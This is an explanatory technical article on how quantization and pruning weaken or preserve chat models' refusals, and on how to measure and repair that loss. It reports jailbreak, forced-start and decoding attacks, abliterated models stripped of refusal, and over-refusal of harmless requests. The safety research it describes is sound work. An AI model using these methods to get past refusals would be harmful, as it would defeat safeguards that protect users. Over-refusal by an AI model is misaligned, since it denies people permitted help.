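# Keeping Language Models Safe Through Quantization and Pruning

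## What quantization and pruning do to a chat model

Quantization and pruning make a trained language model smaller. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer multiplies with a numerical form of the text so far to predict what comes next. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning deletes some of the weights. Both are routine. The chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, as Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

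A chat model's developer has normally trained it to refuse harmful requests and tested whether it does, but often nobody has tested the quantized or pruned copy. The copy may refuse as often as the original, less often or even more often, depending on how it was compressed.

### Why developers compress models

The main reason to quantize a model is to save memory. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB for its weights alone. At 8 bits they take 7 GB, and at 4 bits 3.5 GB. Real files are slightly larger because each small group of weights is stored with a scale, the number used to convert the stored integers back into weights. Kaya counted 8.5 and 4.5 bits per weight in typical 8-bit and 4-bit copies, or about 7.4 GB and 3.9 GB for the same model.

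Storing the weights in fewer bits can also make a model faster. The processor has to fetch the weights again for each token (a word or a piece of one), and for many models this fetching is the bottleneck. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds for Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 of 136 tokens per second at 16 bits, 159 at 8 bits and 212 at 4 bits. The 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take about 350 GB at 16 bits, which requires several graphics processors (GPUs) working together, and about 90 GB at 4 bits.

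### Rounding four weights

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the basic operation as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z

where x is a weight, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring values on the grid) and z is an offset that shifts the whole grid. Symmetric quantization sets z to zero. The scale is then the largest absolute weight in the group divided by the largest integer available, which is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits.

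Take the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.07 and 0.35 at 4 bits. The scale is 0.40/7, or about 0.057.

| Weight x | x/s | Stored integer | Q(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.114 | −0.006 |
| −0.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.400 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.225 | 1 | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| 0.35 | 6.125 | 6 | 0.343 | −0.007 |

The third weight loses 18% of its value. At 8 bits, where the grid is eighteen times finer, it would lose about 1%.

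The model uses weights only in sums of weights times inputs, though. If all four inputs equal 1, the exact sum is 0.14 and the rounded one is 0.114, because the three rounding errors have the same sign. If the third input is −1 instead, the errors cancel exactly. So the damage from rounding depends on the text going through the model as well as on the weights.

One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the second weight had been −2.00, the scale would have been 0.286, and 0.12 and 0.07 would both have rounded to zero. Much of the work on quantization deals with such outliers.

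### Quantizing a finished model

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a finished model without lengthy retraining. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest grid value and needs no data. Most of the better methods also run a small set of texts, called calibration data, through the model to estimate the typical inputs to the weights.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) rounds a weight matrix column by column, adjusting the weights not yet rounded after each column to compensate for the error in the layer's output. It can process 175 billion weights in about four GPU hours. AWQ uses the fact that 0.1% to 1% of channels account for most of the very large activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads). It multiplies weights by channel-wise factors before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factors, which leaves the product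 before rounding unchanged and protects the most important channels. SmoothQuant uses the same scaling to move outliers from the activations into the weights, where they do less harm. Rotation methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant multiply by a rotation matrix, which spreads an outlier over many coordinates. In an example from Rakka and colleagues, a 45° turn changes the vector (1, 10) to about (7.8, 6.4).

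Rotations help most when the activations are also quantized to 4 bits, a setting written W4A4 (W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations). Wee and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on Llama 3.1 8B. The full-precision model scored 7.2. At W4A4, GPTQ alone scored 60.8, which is bad enough to make the model unusable, while the rotation methods QuaRot and SpinQuant scored 8.8 and 8.6.

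All of these methods aim to reproduce the original model's numerical outputs on the calibration texts. Wee and colleagues object that this target contains no term for refusal. If the calibration texts are encyclopaedia articles, as they often are, the method cannot detect changes in the model's answers to harmful requests.

Ready-made quantized models mostly come as AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF files. GGUF is the format used by the llama.cpp program, and its variants have names like Q4_K_M or Q8_0, where the number after the Q is the nominal number of bits per weight.

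### Training with the rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training (QAT) lets the weights adapt to the grid of low-precision values. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of each weight. At every step it rounds the master copy, computes the model's output with the rounded values, and updates the master copy. Engineers call this rounding fake quantization because the rounded values are still ordinary floating-point numbers.

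There is a snag in the update. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a weight moved slightly. Move 0.12 to 0.121 and its rounded value stays at 0.114, so the measured effect is zero. The same holds for nearly every weight nearly all the time, and the model would learn nothing. The straight-through estimator solves this by fiat. In the backward calculation it treats rounding as if it had changed nothing, and hands the gradient for the rounded value directly to the master weight. (If the weight lies outside the range of the grid, it hands over zero.)

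The master copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change the rounded value. Suppose a master weight starts at 0.12, each step raises it by 0.005, and the scale stays fixed. The rounded value stays at 0.114 for the first four steps. The fifth step takes the master weight to 0.145, past the halfway mark at 0.143, and the rounded value jumps to 0.171.

*SiLQ* (2025) presents a simple method of quantization-aware training (QAT) for language models. It inserts rounding with the straight-through estimator, sets the scales from calibration data and refines them during training, and trains the low-bit model to match the outputs of a full-precision one. QAT usually recovers accuracy that post-training quantization (PTQ) loses at 4 bits and below, but it requires a training run, so PTQ remains the common choice for large models.

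### LoRA and QLoRA

Training all the weights of a large model takes far more memory than running it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. At the typical sizes given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a square matrix of width 4096 has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 between them, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trained weights on GPT-3.

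*QLoRA* (2023) introduced the combination of the two ideas, keeping W in 4 bits while training B and A in higher precision, usually 16 bits. Its number format, NF4, has sixteen levels spaced more closely near zero, where most weights lie. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights takes over 780 GB of memory with the ordinary method and under 48 GB with QLoRA.

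*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests several quantization methods for safety, classifies QLoRA as QAT. The fit is loose because QLoRA trains only a correction added to the 4-bit weights, which stay fixed. People mostly use QLoRA to fine-tune a model for their own task, and even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal in an unquantized model. A QLoRA model may therefore have lost refusals through both quantization and fine-tuning.

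### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them, and sparsity is the share of weights pruned. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, so at 50% sparsity it deletes 0.07 and 0.12 from the four weights above. Activation-based pruning also considers the inputs. Wanda, a widely used method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input in the calibration data and deletes the weights with the lowest products. If the typical input were 10 for the 0.07 weight and 1 for the others, that weight would score 0.7, and Wanda would keep it and delete 0.12 and 0.35.

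Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, such as neurons, attention heads or layers. It is cruder than setting individual weights to zero, but it shrinks the model in any file format, while scattered zeros save memory only if the format can skip them.

The small models tested so far refuse far fewer unsafe prompts after compression. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers cut the share of unsafe prompts refused from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a gradual drift under quantization but an abrupt collapse under magnitude pruning, which it attributes to the deletion of small weights that carried the safety training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), refusal also broke down abruptly under Wanda pruning, between 30% and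 50% sparsity, and NF4 quantization preserved it better. Those models take images as well as text, so the breakdown may occur at a different sparsity in text-only models.

### Safety training and the first few words

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, and it will quite often supply burglary instructions when asked. Developers change this with further training on example conversations and on preferences between answers. The older way of using preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, replaces the reward model with a simple classification-style loss.

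DPO needs triples: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For safety these might be a harmful request, a refusal and a compliant reply. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and πref(y) for the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the training. Then

gain(y) = log π(y) − log πref(y)

loss = −log σ(β · [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)])

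where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, both gains are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the compliant reply. With β = 1 the bracket equals log 4, about 1.39, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Since only changes relative to the reference count, the model gains little by drifting far from it, which makes DPO a natural tool for a repair that should restore refusals and leave everything else alone.

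Safety training of this kind acts mostly on the opening of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The pre-trained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead forced safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

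### A refusal that hangs on two tokens

Before generating each token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a harmful request, the only two likely first tokens might be "I", which leads to "I cannot help with that", and "Sure". If the full-precision model scores them 5.0 and 4.8, "I" has a 55% probability when only these two are counted, and a program that always picks the top token will produce a refusal.

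If rounding lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10, the scores become 4.85 and 4.90. The probability of "I" falls only to 49%, but the program now picks "Sure", and a compliant answer is then likely to follow. If the original scores had been 9.0 and 4.0, the program would still have picked "I" despite the same errors. Test scores for general ability may barely change, because the errors are small everywhere and matter only where the two openings had nearly equal scores.

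*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that quantization flips a refusal. It treats quantization as adding normally distributed noise to the model's internal state. If m is the margin by which that state falls on the refusing side of a boundary, and d is the standard deviation of the noise's effect on the margin, the chance of a flip is Φ(−m/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal flips 16% of the time when its margin is d, 2% when it is 2d, and about 0.1% when it is 3d.

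Measurements on other kinds of decisions are consistent with this explanation. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one full-precision model gave its top answer less than 70% probability on 16.3% of the test questions. Those questions accounted for at least 86% of the answers that changed in each of four quantized formats. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) gives the same explanation for models that call software tools, and treats the rounding error in the scores as noise that averages to zero.

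The account's zero average does not fully hold for refusal. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies. When the test forced a compliant opening, the 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate did not change significantly. At 4 bits, two of the models shifted in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past refusals), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests in the same style (over-refusal). Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, when the test forced it to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply.

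Kaya then built comparison copies whose weights had errors of the same size in a different pattern. Random and shuffled errors shifted the models' behavior, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down scaled the shift with it. So thin margins explain which replies are at risk, while the net direction of the shift depends on each copy's particular rounding error. The evidence covers three small models and relies on one author's labelling, but the design is careful, and the result would explain why audits keep producing conflicting results.

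Published results on 4-bit models disagree sharply about refusal. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while text quality scores held steady or improved. No Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points. Kadadekar reports a 23-point drop for an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, while Kaya, using different prompts and quantization software, reports no significant change. Knowing only that a model is 4-bit is not enough to predict how quantization affects its refusals.

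### Where to protect refusal

Engineers can step in at five points between the finished model and the copy on someone's phone.

The earliest opportunity is before compression, when a developer can harden the model by training it so that its refusals survive later changes to the weights. Wider margins would help, and so might refusals that extend beyond the opening words of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which made the models more robust to several attacks, though compression was not among them.

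Whoever runs the quantization can add harmful requests and refusals to the usual calibration texts, so that the method also tries to preserve the outputs that matter for safety.

Wee and colleagues change the optimization objective itself, adding a term that pulls the low-bit model towards the safety-trained original and pushes it away from the pre-trained model that preceded safety training. Optimizing a 7-billion-weight model took about 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 22 without the term.

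Another option is to use a score to identify safety-critical weights, layers or channels and keep them at 8 or 16 bits while reducing the rest to 4. This assumes that a score can find the parts of the model responsible for refusal, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the vision-language models mentioned above, at 50% sparsity, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% after deleting the 30 components ranked highest for refusal and 32.6% after deleting random ones.

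Repairing a model after compression is the last resort, and often the only option for someone who did not compress it. A safety patch is a short training run or weight edit on the compressed model; Chen and colleagues use DPO for theirs and change only selected weights. Pruned models can be retrained in a similar way, but the behavior this restores depends on the training data. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, an unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned version on data that included safety examples brought back both behaviors, while a version retrained without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

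## Measuring how much refusal a repair brings back

To tell whether a repair worked, researchers need to measure refusal in the full-precision model, the compressed copy and the repaired copy. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that answers 30 of 200 harmful requests has an ASR of 15%. The "attack" may be anything from a plainly worded request to an elaborate jailbreak, and the choice heavily affects the score.

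### Deciding what counts as an answer

The simplest way to sort replies is to search them for refusal phrases. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine terms, including "I cannot", "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". That rule would count a working phishing email as a refusal if the model added that phishing is illegal. Kadadekar scored replies with both phrase matching and a language model judge, and the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points for one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B.

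Classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A general chat model can also act as judge if given the request, the reply and scoring instructions. Agreement between such judges is usually high. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers that a smaller model had already judged, and the two agreed on 89.9%. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports 92% agreement between a model judge and human raters. The five raters, all trained linguists, agreed with each other only moderately (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

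The choice of judge can change the size of a result threefold. In Kaya's forced-start test, where Qwen2.5-3B had to continue a compliant opening, the 4-bit copy's rate of harmful replies was higher than the original's by 6.2 points according to a model judge, 11.0 according to Llama Guard and 19.4 according to Kaya's own labels. Much of the gap came from replies cut off at the 128-token limit, many of which opened with a refusal-like preamble and had only just begun to comply. The model judge tended to count only replies that already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted those that had clearly started to deliver it.

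### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so testers also need harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts made for this purpose, and WildJailbreak includes 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

The three full-precision models in Kaya's study already refused, wholly or partly, between 17% and 26% of the XSTest prompts. Quantization raised some refusal rates and lowered others. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style, up from 9.5%, while its rate on XSTest hardly changed. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused 12.4% of the jailbreak-style requests, down from 21.0%. Kaya had not registered the jailbreak-style comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. They still show why ASR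 should be reported alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests. The Llama copy complied with fewer jailbreaks, which on its own looks like a gain in safety, but it also refused more harmless requests.

### The recovered share

The recovered share is the part of the damage that a repair undoes:

recovered share = (ASR compressed − ASR repaired) / (ASR compressed − ASR full precision)

It equals 0 if the repair changed nothing and 1 if the repaired copy has the same ASR as the full-precision model.

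Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 0.3% for full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat in their table of baseline models, and 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ copy in their main table of results. These two numbers don't by themselves show that quantization wiped out the safety training, because the 0.3% comes from a plain test and the 42.4% from a decoding attack, in which the tester varies how the program samples each token. For example, setting top-p to 0.7 restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. The paper's appendix describes generating 49 replies per request under varied settings and having GPT-4 pick the one that scores highest.

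Extra attempts per request raise the ASR of any model. A model that gives a harmful reply on 0.6% of independent tries would give at least one harmful reply to about a quarter of requests if each were tried 49 times.

Under the same attack, at top-p 0.7, the full-precision model scored 25.1% and the quantized model scored 42.4%, so quantization added 17.3 points. The repaired copy, which keeps selected weights at 16 bits, scored 25.0%, or 17.4 points below the quantized model. The recovered share is therefore 17.4/17.3, or 1.01. Using the full-precision model's score without the attack, 0.3%, as the baseline would more than double the apparent damage, to 42.1 points, and reduce the recovered share to 17.4/42.1, or 0.41.

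The same calculation for all six sampling settings gives:

| Sampling setting | Full precision (ASR, %) | 4-bit AWQ (ASR, %) | Repaired (ASR, %) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 30.6 | 0.89 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 1.02 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 26.4 | 0.98 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 0.99 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 23.8 | 0.90 |
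| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 25.0 | 1.01 |

Temperature sets how random the choice of token is, and top-k limits it to the k most likely tokens. The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. The text gives the 42.4% as the result at a temperature of 0.95, but the table lists 37.1% for that temperature. Another table lists 17.4% for a 4-bit AWQ copy, with no test specified.

A recovered share above 1 means the repaired copy answers fewer harmful requests than the original. For the 8-bit copy at temperature 0.95, the ASR was 29.8% at full precision, 35.5% after quantization and 26.8% after the repair, for a share of 1.53. That could be a real improvement, over-refusal or chance, and the share alone is not enough to tell which. In the top-p 0.7 row, a copy that refused every request would have a share of 2.45.

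If compression leaves the ASR unchanged, the denominator is zero and the recovered share is undefined. If compression lowers the ASR, a repair that lowers it further has a negative share. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with Kaya's jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% at 4 bits. A patch that reduced it further to 30% would have a recovered share of −0.47, even though the model had become harder to jailbreak. In such cases it is better to report only the three rates.

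One advantage of the ratio is that a judge's errors cancel if it misses the same share of harmful replies in every model. If it misses half of them, for example, the numerator and denominator are both halved. The errors do not cancel if the repair changes the style of the replies, for instance by adding long preambles that push the harmful part past the length limit.

### Scores that do not track refusal

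Some papers on safety-preserving quantization report scores on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about topics such as ethics, physical health and illegal activities. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on an "abliterated" copy, modified to remove its ability to refuse. Both scored 73.9%. Human raters also read the two models' free-form replies to 1,067 provocative questions, and judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, compared with 58.7% of the abliterated copy's. On SafetyBench's questions about illegal activities, the abliterated copy scored 70.5% and the original 46.4%.

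This makes sense because the tester takes whichever answer option the model gives the highest score. The model never gets a request it could refuse, so the result reflects whether it can recognize the safe option, but is weak evidence of what it would write for a user who wanted the unsafe one.

Changes in perplexity don't always match changes in how a model responds to harmful prompts. Kaya made a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the real 4-bit rounding error. Its perplexity on harmless replies rose by about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, yet its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity rose by about 30% in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but its rate of harmful replies after a forced start did not change significantly.

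Kadadekar tested whether general quality scores do any better. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models in four families, with up to seven GGUF formats per model plus AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar measured quality with a coherence score and two measures of how closely a reply matches a reference text (BERTScore and ROUGE-L). The safety measures were refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Kadadekar flagged a copy as dangerous if its quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate dropped by at least 10.

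Nine copies met this rule and a tenth came close. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points in BERTScore but lost 68 points in refusal rate, and the GPTQ copy of Phi-2 gained 3.2 and lost 55. Quality checks caught the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where both quality and safety collapsed. But for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others, so no general rule could link them.

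Examining the models' activations did not help much either. The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations whose strength largely governs whether the model refuses. It stayed almost the same in every quantized copy that Kadadekar probed (cosine similarity above 0.97), including copies that had mostly stopped refusing. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals worked better, flagging all ten bad copies and clearing 23 of the 45 compressed ones. However, Kadadekar fitted the score to the same copies and warns that it would need recalibrating elsewhere. The largest models in the study have about 7 billion weights, and no human checked the labels.

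### A few hundred prompts

Many refusal tests use 100 to 500 prompts. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a single measured ASR.

| Measured ASR | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5.9 | ±4.2 | ±2.6 |
| 25% | ±8.5 | ±6.0 | ±3.8 |
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.4 |

A model that answers none of 100 harmful requests could still have a true ASR of up to about 3%.

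The recovered share is even less certain, because it combines three measured rates. In the top-p 0.7 row above, the share was 1.01. Its plausible range would be roughly 0.3 to 1.7 with 100 independent prompts per model, and 0.7 to 1.3 with 500. At temperature 0.95, where quantization did less damage, the range would be more than twice as wide. Showing that one method recovers 90% and another 100% usually takes thousands of prompts.

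Giving all the models the same prompts reduces the margin of error when comparing them. Kaya used 562 prompts in the forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B. The model judge gave the full-precision model and the 4-bit copy different verdicts on 101 of them, and in 68 of those the 4-bit copy was the harmful one. If quantization had no net effect, the 101 should split about evenly. The paired comparison gives a margin of about ±3.5 points on the 6.2-point rise in the rate of harmful responses, against ±4.8 if each model had answered a different set of 562 prompts.

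A measurement of refusal has to count changes in both directions, because a count of lost refusals alone can't fall below zero, so even pure noise would look like damage. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* concludes from 100 prompts per model that compression systematically degrades refusal, and it emphasizes the share of refusals lost. For the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, that share was 5%, but 21% of the verdicts changed in total. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, the other 16 changes were towards refusal, and the copy refused more often than the original. By the same arithmetic, five of the six 4-bit copies had at least as many changes towards refusal as away from it.

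### Is the shift more than noise?

If any disturbance of the same size weakened refusal by the same amount, damage from quantization would show only that the model is fragile. In November 2026, Kaya designed the comparison copies with matched errors to test this on the two models whose behavior had shifted, and registered the main tests and the decision rule before the data came in.

The 4-bit copy computes with W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya built 16-bit copies with altered versions of E. The mirror copy used W − E, which reverses the sign of every error. Three copies shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three more replaced them with normally distributed noise. These seven copies kept the total size of the error in each row of a weight matrix the same as in the 4-bit copy. Another copy used half of E, and another used twice E.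 As a check, Kaya also stored W + E at 16 bits, and this copy reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
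| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The figures are changes from full precision in the rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points. The six shuffled and random copies averaged +0.4 for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The real shift was 5.8 points above that average for Qwen and 9.1 points below it for Llama.

The evidence that the specific rounding error caused the shift is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged −4.8, nearly half of the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not reverse when the error is reversed. Six random draws is also a small sample.

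For judging a repair, the spread between copies matters more than the average. One random change to the weights lowered Llama's compliance by 7.3 points and another raised it by 6.5. A safety patch also changes the weights, so if a single patched copy improves by 5 points, the gain may be due to chance.

### Quantized copies that keep their refusals

Several careful comparisons found little or no loss to repair. Kharinaev and colleagues applied four quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct at 4 and 2 bits. They built a test set of 1,067 English questions by keeping those that GPT-4o rated likely to make a model decline, then removing poor ones by hand. Five raters labelled the replies of four versions of Llama. They judged 90.59% of the full-precision model's replies safe, and 90.75% of those from a 4-bit copy made with QUIK, a method that leaves the most important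 weight columns unquantized. That difference is well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points. They judged only 78.8% of replies safe from a 2-bit copy made with another method, QUIP#, partly because 6.3% of its replies were gibberish or repetition.

The best method depended on the model. According to the model judge, QUIK kept Llama's safe share at about 93% but cut Mistral's from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ lowered Llama's safe share by 3.6 points and Mistral's by only 1.7.

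Some GGUF formats look fairly reliable. In Kadadekar's matrix, the Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 copies all stayed within 3 points of their baselines. Kaya also found no significant shift in the 8-bit copies on jailbreak prompts. In the tests where the default 4-bit format had shifted the two models, their Q4_K_M copies showed no significant shift. Bits per weight do not explain this, because the Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-3B uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as another 4-bit copy whose rate of harmful replies rose by 4.1 points.

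### Controls for a repair claim

A paper that claims to restore refusal should first show that the compressed copy lost some. After that it needs five controls.

- The full-precision, compressed and repaired models should face the same attack, with the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and judge. Chen and colleagues do this in their comparison across six sampling settings, which is why the recovered shares above mean something.
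- Harmless requests that look harmful should go to all three models too. General tests of helpfulness are no substitute, because most of their questions give a model no reason to refuse.
- Matched noise should show whether the method matters. If the repair edits a million weights, the researchers should also edit a million randomly chosen weights by the same amounts, several times, and check how often the ASR falls as far.
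- A plain copy at higher precision should be in the table, preferably one with the same file size as the repaired model. In Chen and colleagues' top-p 0.7 test, ordinary 8-bit AWQ scored 39.1% and so recovered only 0.19 of the damage. For the models in Kaya's study, 8 bits would have been enough.
- Several seeds are necessary wherever chance enters, in sampling replies and in training the repair. Two sampled runs of the same full-precision weights gave different verdicts on 15% of Kaya's prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B.

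## Safety examples in the calibration data

Most quantization and pruning methods already run calibration data through the model, so replacing some of those texts with harmful requests and refusals would add almost no compute and would not make the finished model larger. Whether it works depends on what information each method takes from the texts.

### What each method takes from the texts

GPTQ uses the texts to weigh rounding errors against each other. Take one row of a weight matrix. Let e be the list of its rounding errors, and X the table of inputs that reach the row, with one line per calibration token. The squared error in the row's output, summed over all tokens, is

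‖Xe‖² = eᵀHe, where H = XᵀX

H has an entry for every pair of inputs. An entry is large if the two inputs tend to be large together on the calibration texts. After rounding one weight, GPTQ uses H to calculate how far the remaining weights should move to offset the error.

Suppose the calibration text has three tokens, which produce the inputs (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) to two weights. H then has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and 3 off it. If rounding lowers the first weight by 0.006, the squared error over the three tokens is 0.000216. Raising the second weight by 3/2 × 0.006 = 0.009 cuts the error to 0.000054, a quarter of that. Suppose a harmful request then produces the inputs (1, −1), which never occurred in the calibration text. The adjustment increases the output error on this request from 0.006 to 0.015, even though it reduced the error on the calibration text.

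AWQ uses less information from the calibration texts. It records the typical size of the input to each channel, derives a scaling factor from it, and tries several scaling strengths to find the one with the smallest output error on those texts. In the four-weight example from the first section, the weight 0.07 rounds to 0.057. If its typical input is 10, AWQ might multiply the weight by √10 before rounding. The result, 0.221, rounds to 0.229, and dividing by √10 gives 0.072. This reduces the output error for an input of 10 from 0.13 to 0.02. But if the calibration texts only produce inputs of about 1 to that channel, AWQ would not enlarge the weight, and a request that produces an input of 10 would get the full error of 0.13.

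Wanda takes only the size of each weight's input, which enters its pruning score:

score = |W| × ‖X‖₂

where ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of the weight's input. In the notation of *Pruning for Protection* (2024), that sum runs over every token of every sequence in the batch.

SparseGPT, another pruning method, uses the matrix H as GPTQ does, so the calibration texts affect both which weights it deletes and how it adjusts the remaining ones. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) uses this difference from Wanda to explain why SparseGPT gains more from well-chosen texts. After calibration on a mix weighted towards mathematics, the SparseGPT model scored 63.2 on mathematics and the Wanda model 46.1, but their scores on code differed by only 3.3 points. Magnitude pruning cannot benefit from better texts because it uses no calibration data.

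*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), the first broad study of the subject, found that the choice of calibration text can substantially change a compressed model's general ability. This does not show that refusal depends on that choice to the same degree.

### Behavior that the texts never exercise

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, gives a mathematical argument for why a behavior missing from the calibration data gets little protection. The argument concerns the margin by which a model favors one way of continuing over another, such as refusing over complying. It assumes that

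- the loss on the calibration texts rises quadratically as the weights move, with each weight contributing separately, so that a single number H_j measures how much the loss depends on weight j;
- the quantizer spends its bits optimally for that loss, which leaves weight j with an error of variance θ/H_j, where θ depends on the total number of bits (the variance can't exceed the weight's own);
- the margin responds to small weight changes in proportion, with sensitivity s_j to weight j.

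Ferrara defines the coverage of a behavior as the average of H_j over the weights it depends on, weighted by the squared sensitivities:

C = Σ H_j s_j² / Σ s_j²

The proposition is then that the rounding shifts the margin by a random amount whose variance is

θ Σ s_j²/H_j ≥ θ Σ s_j² / C

So low coverage forces a large shift, however well the quantizer does its job on the calibration texts.

If one weight has H = 4 and another has H = 0.25, the margin shift has variance θ/4 for a behavior that depends only on the first weight and 4θ for a behavior that depends only on the second. The second behavior's typical shift is therefore four times as large. If both behaviors start with a margin twice the first behavior's typical shift, the flip formula from the first section gives a 2% chance that the first behavior flips and a 31% chance that the second does.

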